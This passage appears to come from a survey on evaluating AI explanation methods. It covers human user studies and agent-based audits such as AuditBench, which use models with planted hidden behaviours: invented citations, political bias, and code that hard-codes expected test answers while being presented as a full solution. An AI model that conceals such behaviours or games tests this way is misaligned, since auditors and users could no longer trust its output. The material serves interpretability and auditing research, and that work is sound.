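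Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. On census data, Composite had the second-highest average rating (5.10) but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census data. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, though these ranges do not rule out a modest link.

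### Heatmaps and prototypes under one protocol

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of image explanations, each with 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two of the four methods they studied, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of a photograph to small patches from the training images, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree.

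In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four classes and tried to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues used photographs of bird species and hid the species' names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew.

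| Result on bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the prediction when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted the prediction when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

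People accepted most of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. A useful explanation should make people accept right predictions much more often than wrong ones. ProtoPNet did best by that measure, with a gap of about 20 points, compared with only 5 for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM clearly came first in the distinction task when the model was right. The better method therefore depends on the task, although some of this reversal may be due to chance, because individual scores varied widely.

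The Grad-CAM heatmaps helped participants work out which class the classifier had predicted, but did not show them when the prediction was wrong. For misclassified images, participants identified the predicted class 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time.

### Preferences

Participants in these image studies still valued explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

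In the largest preference study here, *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 people an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. From 4,970 answers, they calculated how often people chose each method when it was one of the two options. A method that shows the most similar training examples won 89.6% of its comparisons on images, 70.9% on audio and 84.8% on heart recordings. On text, it won only 43.7%, while LIME won 70.4%.

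Jeyakumar and colleagues stress that these figures measure what appeals to people without expertise, not which method is best. For example, people may dislike a heatmap that highlights the sky around an airplane, even if the classifier relies on the sky. The study did not test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone predict the model's behavior.

The way researchers summarize ratings can also make explanations look more popular than they are. *MetaExplainer* (2025) counts neutral answers as positive when it reports that 93% of respondents were "positive" about explanations based on similar cases. The average rating for whether these explanations helped people understand the system was 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 5.

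Preferences can also depend on the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations of automated devices in homes and offices. For each of six confusing scenes, such as a locked meeting room, seventeen people ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Neither type was preferred overall. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and the explanation suggested an action they could take.

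Participants rated the causal explanations much higher than the counterfactuals for language (4.24 against 2.94 on average) and slightly lower for content (3.53 against 3.65). With 17 people, the difference in content is too small to mean much. The difference in language could come from the template for the counterfactuals, which produced awkward sentences, such as one stating that the door would be open if it was not before 8:30 a.m. The causal version stated more simply that the door was locked because it was before 8:30. In another scene, the causal explanation was only that no rule had run, while the counterfactual named the meeting that kept a speaker off. Because the explanations differed in wording and information as well as type, the ratings don't isolate the effect of type.

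The study by Trapp and colleagues has other limits. They recruited participants through personal contacts, and the scenes that favored causal explanations came early, before people had got used to the counterfactual wording. The devices followed explicit rules rather than a trained model. The study measured only rankings and ratings, so it can't show which type of explanation would help someone predict or control the devices.

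### Four query classes on one loan task

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. Participants had no AI help, an AI's prediction without an explanation, or a prediction with an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. Those who saw a prediction also saw the AI's confidence in it and the AI's overall accuracy.

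Feature-based explanations, the type researchers study most, did not improve decision accuracy over the other conditions. People found counterfactuals harder to understand, but with them they agreed with the AI more often and reported less mental effort, particularly when the AI was right. It is less clear how much this improved decisions, because the abstract reports higher overall accuracy with counterfactuals, while the introduction describes only a potential improvement.

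An explanation can look more useful than it is if it makes people agree with the AI more often. Suppose an explanation contains no useful information but persuades people to follow the AI in 80% of cases instead of 70%. If the AI is right on six of the eight loans, their average accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. If the AI is right on only two, their average accuracy falls from 40% to 35%. An experiment on decision quality therefore has to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

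Cau and Spano review earlier studies with conflicting results. In a study on predicting income, examples improved decisions when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations tended to make people follow it when it was wrong. In a study on stock trading, examples did worse than features or rules when the AI was wrong but displayed high confidence, because people followed it more often. The studies differed in their tasks, the AI's displayed confidence and the explanations, any of which could account for the conflict.

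Reviews describe the same inconsistency across many studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results often conflicted on trust, understanding and performance. It also describes a study in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. Many comparisons leave out this demanding baseline. If showing the AI's confidence helps as much as any type of explanation, the choice between types hardly matters for that task.

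### Whether automated metrics can replace readers

User studies are slow and their results are noisy, so automated metrics that could predict those results would be useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation's accuracy helps only if it improves the reader's understanding.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly trace edges. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information technology to one of the three methods. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with saliency maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. Kares and colleagues also scored the maps on seven automated metrics.

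| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions on single images | Metrics on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME and Guided Backpropagation, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the three methods, so their ranking depended on whether they were compared by ratings, performance or metrics.

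The differences in performance are small. The study also had no group without saliency maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. A participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong as often as the classifier was, which might be more or less than 37% of the time.

Kares and colleagues also examined whether each metric predicted people's accuracy estimates within each method. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of these a better metric score went with worse estimates. For example, people's estimates were better with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that were more sensitive to small changes in the image, although higher sensitivity counts as a worse score. The exact pattern is uncertain because each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis didn't separate a metric's effect from other differences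 between the classes.

Independent studies support the broader conclusion that these metrics can't replace user studies. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and three metrics of how well a Grad-CAM heatmap covers the object. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* had found a similarly weak link for faithfulness scores.

Counterfactual metrics can also fail to match people's preferences. In a pilot with 20 crowdworkers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. People may judge the effort behind a change differently from the designer of the distance measure. Choudhury and colleagues then built a model of how people choose, which predicted their preferences 84.37%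 of the time. Because preference is only weakly linked to performance, the counterfactuals people prefer may not help them understand the AI model.

Researchers can use a metric to eliminate explanations that misdescribe the model before recruiting participants. But to compare how much two explanations help people, they need to test them on people, unless earlier studies have shown that the metric predicts people's performance on the same kind of task.

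### Differences besides the explanation

Researchers have to turn a method's output into a display, and what they leave out can affect the method's score. A complete ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, but Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical details after pilot studies. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions in a row, but their participants made only the last two because the full tree had overwhelmed people in the pilots. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this protocol hides the activation values and splits the prototypes by class, unlike the models themselves. The results therefore apply to simplified versions of these methods, which might rank differently if they were simplified in another way.

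Reading time is hard to equalize. The average study lasted 13.6 minutes for ProtoPNet and 6.9 for Grad-CAM. Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same number of explained examples but let them read at their own pace. They note that one could equalize reading time instead, which would match the conditions of a bank clerk who has two minutes per application. A short explanation could help more under a time limit, even if a longer one helps more when readers can take their time.

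Explanations within a query class also differ in how much information they give. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as the reader and found that attributions naming whole sentences helped far more than attributions naming single words, although both came from the same method. More information doesn't always help, however. Hase and Bansal's Composite display contained four explanations and produced no clear gain.

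Readers may also use the same explanation in different ways. *CoAX* (2026) balanced its sample by reasoning strategy rather than by type of explanation, partly because people used importance scores in more varied ways. An average result for feature attribution can therefore combine results from people who add up the scores and people who look only at the top feature.

Some experiments can't separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the task or the model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added written explanations to seven kinds of XAI visualization and found that people felt they understood all seven better. But each visualization appeared in only one scenario, so a larger gain for one of them could be due to its scenario. Hase and Bansal's Prototype method has a related problem because it is itself a classifier. People who saw its explanations were probably predicting the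 outputs of a different model than people who saw LIME's, and one model may be easier to predict.

### Estimating the most an explanation could add

An explanation may fail to help because it is poor or because no explanation could help much with the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to distinguish these possibilities with an *oracle*, an artificial saliency map designed to reveal the correct answer. Most test images with the same correct answer had the same highlighting pattern, so a reader who learned the patterns could answer most questions without understanding the model.

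People with machine-learning experience did two tasks. In model selection, they judged which of two models was more likely to be right about whether a photograph contained a bus or train. In counterfactual simulation, they judged whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's prediction. Some saw explanations only while studying 32 training examples, and others also saw them during the test. The table shows the share of correct answers.

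| Explanation | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% ± 9.7 | 56.9% ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% ± 9.1 | 65.3% ± 12.3 |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% ± 10.4 | 63.3% ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% ± 9.8 | 58.3% ± 11.5 |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% ± 8.9 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

The oracle, a saliency map that revealed the answer, raised accuracy on these tasks by only 8 and 11 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Readers may have needed more examples to learn what the highlighting meant. Because even the oracle didn't reliably help, the low scores for the real methods are weak evidence that SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM contains nothing useful. They would be stronger evidence if people had scored close to 100% with the oracle.

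Uplift can also be measured as a share of the oracle's gain. On counterfactual simulation, SmoothGrad's gain of 6.4 points, with maps shown throughout, is 57% of the oracle's 11.2. This share is more informative than the raw gain because it accounts for how much a saliency map could achieve on the task. However, the intervals are far too wide to rely on this figure, and the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only about six people in most conditions. On model selection, people who saw SmoothGrad only during training scored higher than people with the oracle, so the oracle is only an approximate upper bound.

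The timing of the explanations seemed to matter more than the method. In the model selection task, scores differed by 31 points between the two SmoothGrad groups, only one of which also saw the maps during the test. One possible reason, based on readers' descriptions, is that people who saw explanations throughout tended to interpret each map separately, while those who saw them only in training more often looked for similar examples. In the blurring task, 83.3% of people without explanations noticed that negative predictions never changed, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The maps may have distracted readers from a simple pattern that was enough to answer half the questions.

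An oracle made from saliency maps sets a limit only for saliency maps, since a sentence stating the same pattern might help much more. To compare query classes, researchers would need an oracle in each form, or a limit that doesn't depend on form. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes the second approach by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information. Its reanalysis of two earlier studies estimates that explanations that helped people make full use of the information in the input could raise their accuracy, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, by roughly 10% in one study and 15% in the other. Researchers can then compare that limit with real readers' gain from each type of explanation.

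## Experiments with AI agents as readers

A person who has seen an explanation can't then attempt the task as if they hadn't, and a study with a few dozen people rarely gives a precise result. Researchers can avoid both problems by using an agent as the reader. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can call software tools. It starts each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can measure uplift by having the same agent attempt a task with and without an explanation, hundreds of times each.

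Uplift makes it possible to compare tools whose outputs have nothing in common. Many methods for explaining a large language model return neither scores for its inputs nor a changed input. They work on its activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). Four of them are common in these experiments:

- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that translates the activations into a few active features from a large dictionary, in which each feature has a short label.
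- The *logit lens* treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the tokens that the model would output from there.
- A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, to push its answers in some direction, such as toward honesty.
- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.

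An agent can read the output of all four, so researchers can give it one tool at a time and compare how often it succeeds.

Most of these tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider it unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are enough to address the failures that tests of behavior miss. Uplift experiments bear on this question because the agent without the tool can observe only the model's behavior.

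### Searching for a planted behavior

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it rarely discloses when asked. One model invents citations about AI safety, and another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers know which behavior each model has, so they can check the agent's answer.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it has one extra tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then names ten possible behaviors. The run counts as a success if another language model judges that any of the ten matches the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model, or 896 runs per configuration.

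The tools fall into three categories. Black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model, for example by having the model continue plain text instead of answering in a chat. White-box tools read or alter the model's activations. Scaffolded tools are black-box tools in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts. The software runs them all and returns the results to the agent in one batch.

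| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| The other two scaffolded tools | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques helped the agent only when a helper wrote the prompts, raising its success rate by 16 to 22.5 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering were the strongest white-box tools, but each beat the default agent on only eight of the 14 behaviors.

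A tool that performs poorly on average can still find something that the default agent misses. Summaries of test conversations lowered the agent's overall success rate, but they increased the number of runs in which it identified a model that gives in to users who are wrong, from 17 of 64 to 41. For a model that cares strongly about animal welfare, the number fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Someone with time for two investigations might therefore do better with two different tools than with the best tool twice.

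Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, on a model that is skeptical of proposals to regulate AI. The default agent identified this behavior in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which showed it features about AI governance and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so the autoencoder wasn't the best tool even here. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

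The success rule is lenient. An agent gets full credit for naming the right behavior among ten guesses, even if the other nine would be false leads for an auditor acting on its report. The comparison is fair in that every configuration gets ten guesses, but a tool that only helped the agent discard wrong guesses would show no uplift.

### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. To find out how often this happens, Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigation. In one test, they ran a tool on fixed prompts and had a language model name ten behaviors from the output alone. In another, a language model that already knew the planted behavior judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The second test is easier to pass because recognizing evidence for a known answer is easier than coming up with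 the answer. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

One of the three reasons they give is that the agent doesn't use the tools it has. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on a set of behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably brought out.

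A tool can also lead the agent away from an approach that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often report faults they don't have. The agent notices that the steered and unsteered answers differ, and spends its effort on the false report. Similarly, agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent.

Finally, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. When given impossible programming problems, one model writes code that contains the expected test answers and presents that code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

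Low uplift can therefore mean that the tool provides little useful information or that this agent can't use it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that better agents may narrow the gap. Testing agents with an artificial tool whose output clearly identified the planted behavior would help distinguish these possibilities, much as Im and colleagues used an artificial saliency map with human readers. If agents still failed with such a tool, their own limitations would be the cause.

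### Predicting the effect of an edit

Planted behaviors may be easier or harder to explain than behaviors that a model picked up in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a test around the second kind. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds and investigates such behaviors in four steps:

1. It samples 30 responses from the model under study to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
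2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior, which stays the same from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. A language model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops the investigations that score poorly.

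One prompt contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses. When it kept the original names but removed the rest of the script, the mistake appeared in about 93% of responses. The names max and min had caused the mistake, rather than the surrounding code.

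Each investigation supplies up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points." Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. The wide margin is necessary because, with 30 responses per rate, chance alone can shift a measured change by ten points or more. The false claims are not easy to spot, since each comes from an edit that the investigating agent thought worth trying. After the researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that did not repeat, 1,294 claims remained for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

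The reader in this test is a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, which gets the conversation and one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline version has no other input. Each of the other versions can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of a single activation.

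The main score is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test for Gemma-3-27B with two other companies' models as the predictor.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
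| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them hurt Gemini. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. With the conversation alone, Opus was right about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, those figures were 63% and 81%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, went from about 73% to about 72%.

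Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result in several ways, but none produced any uplift. When they varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings overnight. They restored all the claims that their filters had removed. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without its step-by-step reasoning. All four authors had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious interest in finding that the tool didn't work.

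A different experiment in the same paper shows that uplift can depend on the reader. Karvonen and colleagues used explanations from the pipeline to train two models to explain their own behavior in words. They then gave the models' explanations to five predictors, ranging from a small open model to Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weakest predictors and hurt the strongest. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, and the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. An explanation tested only on a weak agent could therefore look useful even when a better reader should ignore it. Neither this study nor AuditBench compares its agents with people, so their results don't show which tools would help a human auditor.

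### Tool outputs that name the parts but not the link

To find out why the tools failed, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, in each of which an edit did change the behavior. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior. But only three claims (0.6%) had a description that the predictor had requested and that stated that one caused the other. The figure rose to only 1.2% when they checked the descriptions for every token in the conversation, so poor choice of tokens wasn't the reason it was low.

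For example, a tool that reported "a, b and c are all active, and the output is 1" for the three-feature classifier would be accurate. But it would not help anyone predict whether setting b alone to 0 changes the output, because that depends on how the model combines the three features.

Vaguer hints were more common. Another language model, which was not told which claims were true, found at least one supporting hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. So the descriptions contained some information, but the predictor could already get nearly all of it from the conversation. Adding the hints to the predictor's estimates raised the AUROC by 0.001.

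The tools influenced the predictor. The natural-language autoencoder reversed the predictor's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than four fifths of these reversals were to "no effect". That answer is correct for false claims but wrong for true ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity from memory and lowered its estimate for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case, the descriptions helped by showing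 that Gemma was repeating a memorized phrase about some code instead of responding to the context, and the predictor raised its estimate for a true claim from 0.25 to 0.72.

### Why the two studies differ

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of planted behaviors, including AuditBench, in which they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. The contrast holds for activation oracles, which helped on some of AuditBench's models. It is weaker for sparse autoencoders, which gave little benefit in either study apart from isolated cases. Three differences between the tests could make an activation oracle useful in one and useless in the other.

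Planted behaviors tend to leave traces that are out of place in the conversation. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can read which concepts are active just before the model answers and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this strategy finds nothing when the behavior is natural, because the cause is usually already in the prompt. The names max and min, for instance, are visible in the prompt, and the open question is whether they affect the model's behavior.

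The tasks also differ. An AuditBench agent doesn't know what it is looking for at the start, so a single unexpected feature about AI regulation can help a lot. A CHIVE predictor is given a specific hypothesis and has to judge whether it is right. Supporters of interpretability tools often say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which CHIVE doesn't test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that these suggestions help much when someone has already noticed a particular behavior. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to a cause, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, four cases is a small sample, and searching a model for an unknown behavior is a different problem because there is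 nothing yet to describe.

The third difference is that AuditBench agents could question and steer the model, whereas CHIVE's predictors can only read activations. The best tools in AuditBench worked by producing many new responses. CHIVE's restriction is necessary because a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment that decides whether the claim is true. But it excludes steering and every other tool that works by intervention, so the result covers only some of the tools interpretability researchers use.

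The two benchmarks also used different agents and different models, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Running CHIVE's prediction test on AuditBench's models could help show this. The likely reason for the differing results would be the type of behavior if activation oracles then gave some uplift, and the task or the restricted access if they still gave none.

AuditBench can show whether a tool helps an agent discover something it wasn't told to look for, at least in models with planted behaviors. CHIVE can show whether a tool tells a reader more about causes than they could work out from the conversation. Success on CHIVE has no direct practical value, because anyone who can query the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues see it as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. If a tool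 fails on CHIVE, that is a bad sign for its use on those questions. It is also unclear how much any tool could have improved the predictions, because some claims may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

### How rankings depend on the test models

The AuditBench ranking is an average over four equal groups of models, which the researchers trained in different ways. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in two of the groups, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% in the other two. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool's format matches the training data of the two groups where it did best. In the hardest group, no tool improved on the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse. The effect of the white-box tools also varied by group. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to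 46.9% in the most favorable group, and would have looked useful if the researchers had tested only that group, but they lowered the rate by more than three points in two others.

Test models can also have faults that nobody intended. In a first version of their experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in the training data had caused some models to add an invented user reply after their own answers. This happened in 20.3% of the investigations they checked. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models, and reran all the experiments.

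Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of training more directly. They gave small models (about a billion parameters) three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. Differences in the tools' scores are therefore unlikely to reflect a stronger or weaker behavior. They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

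The scores still varied widely with the training method, and the methods that produced the most readable models differed across behaviors, tools and base models. Training a second model on the first one's answers had the most consistent effect. Activation oracles identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in these second-generation ones. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, though this test covered only one behavior.

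Szablewski and colleagues measured each tool on its own scale, so their results don't show which tool is best. But if the better tool depends on how a model was trained, a benchmark that uses a single training method can favor one tool or another depending on the method chosen. Most of their tests also involved comparing the trained model with the original. Activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse without that comparison, which is rarely possible for a commercial model.

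Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for a pattern in this variation. They suspected that training a model on one narrow behavior can damage its other abilities, and that this damage affects how well the tools work. When they re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about the behavior in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They also retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. A benchmark made of damaged models could therefore understate how well the logit lens works. This might partly explain the logit lens's poor result in AuditBench, but three AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues checked had kept about 95% of the original model's score on instruction-following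 tests.

Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in medical models. One made the model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, one led it to choose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and one led it to choose lower doses for Asian patients. An agent investigated 163 of these models three times each, using either ordinary prompts alone or prompts plus honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools helped with the race bias, but steering reduced the agent's score on the age bias. The positive result for steering on race also differs from AuditBench, where honesty steering was the worst configuration and had strongly negative uplift. The two studies used different agents, which may explain some of that difference, but steering's effect reversed between race and age even with the same agent, base model and tool.

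There was no simple rule for which medical models were easier to read. Among the models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens showed more tokens related to the bias when the model had kept more of its medical knowledge. Among those with the gender bias, it showed fewer bias-related tokens when the model had kept more of its ability to chat. These are correlations across models that differed in several ways, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that preserving a model's abilities changes the tools' results.

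## Summarising explanations of different types

A bank deciding how to explain its lending model may want a summary of what researchers know about SHAP, a counterfactual generator and a rule extractor, and that summary can cover each method separately. An applicant rejected by the model needs a summary of what all three methods show about that one decision. This summary has to combine answers to different questions, and it can mislead even when every answer is true.

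### Records that describe a method

A *method record* is a short, standard description of an explanation method's query, output, assumptions and supporting evidence. The table gives records for two methods from earlier sections, applied to the three-feature classifier, which outputs 1 when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1.

| Field | One-at-a-time removal | Minimal counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
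| Query | How far does the output drop when one feature alone goes to 0? | Which changes flip the output, with none to spare? |
| Output | one number per feature | one or more sets of changes |
| Assumptions | 0 is a sensible stand-in for an absent feature | each feature can take its other value |
| Model runs for d features | d + 1 | up to 2^d for a complete list |
| Evidence | exact, but only for single changes | one run confirms that a set flips the output, but only a full search finds every set |

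Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose a much fuller record, with 36 fields in five groups:

- *Functional* (nine fields): which models and data the method works with, whether it explains one output or the whole model, and how long it takes.
- *Operational* (ten): who the explanation is for, what form it takes, and whether it supports causal conclusions.
- *Usability* (eleven): how true the explanation is to the model, how well it carries over to similar cases, how short it is, and whether the reader can act on it.
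- *Safety* (four): what the explanation gives away, how people could misuse it, how stable it is, and how uncertain.
- *Validation* (two): user studies and automated experiments.

Several of these fields cover issues that benchmarks usually omit. For example, a counterfactual can reveal a model's exact income threshold, and an explanation of a nearest-neighbor model can reveal someone's training record. Sokol and Flach suggest replacing exact values with phrases such as "slightly more", which protects the model but gives an applicant less guidance on what to do.

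They also want each sheet to state whether an entry describes the method in theory or a particular piece of software. In principle, someone who receives a counterfactual could ask for another that involves the features they care about. This isn't possible with a program that always returns the same counterfactual, and readers wouldn't learn that from a sheet that covered only the theory.

As a demonstration, Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME. They argue that such a sheet could have prevented some of the problems others later found in LIME, including unstable explanations. This is plausible, but an empty field for stability can only prompt a developer to run a test. Sokol and Flach did not study whether people who read the sheets choose better methods.

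Filling in the fields correctly is also harder than it looks. Sokol and Flach define soundness as how true an explanation is to the model, and completeness as how well it carries over to other cases. They write that simple counterfactuals put completeness before soundness because each concerns a single case. By their definitions, the order should be reversed, because one run of the model can confirm that a counterfactual is true to the model, but the counterfactual may not apply to anybody else.

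### Fields that fit every type

Any explanation method has a query, an intended audience and a running time, so these fields never have to stay empty. Fields for the quality of an explanation are more difficult. A widely used list of such qualities is Co-12, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023. All twelve names begin with "co". Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe its three groups:

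- content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complex the features in the explanation are)
- presentation: compactness, composition and confidence
- user: context, coherence and controllability

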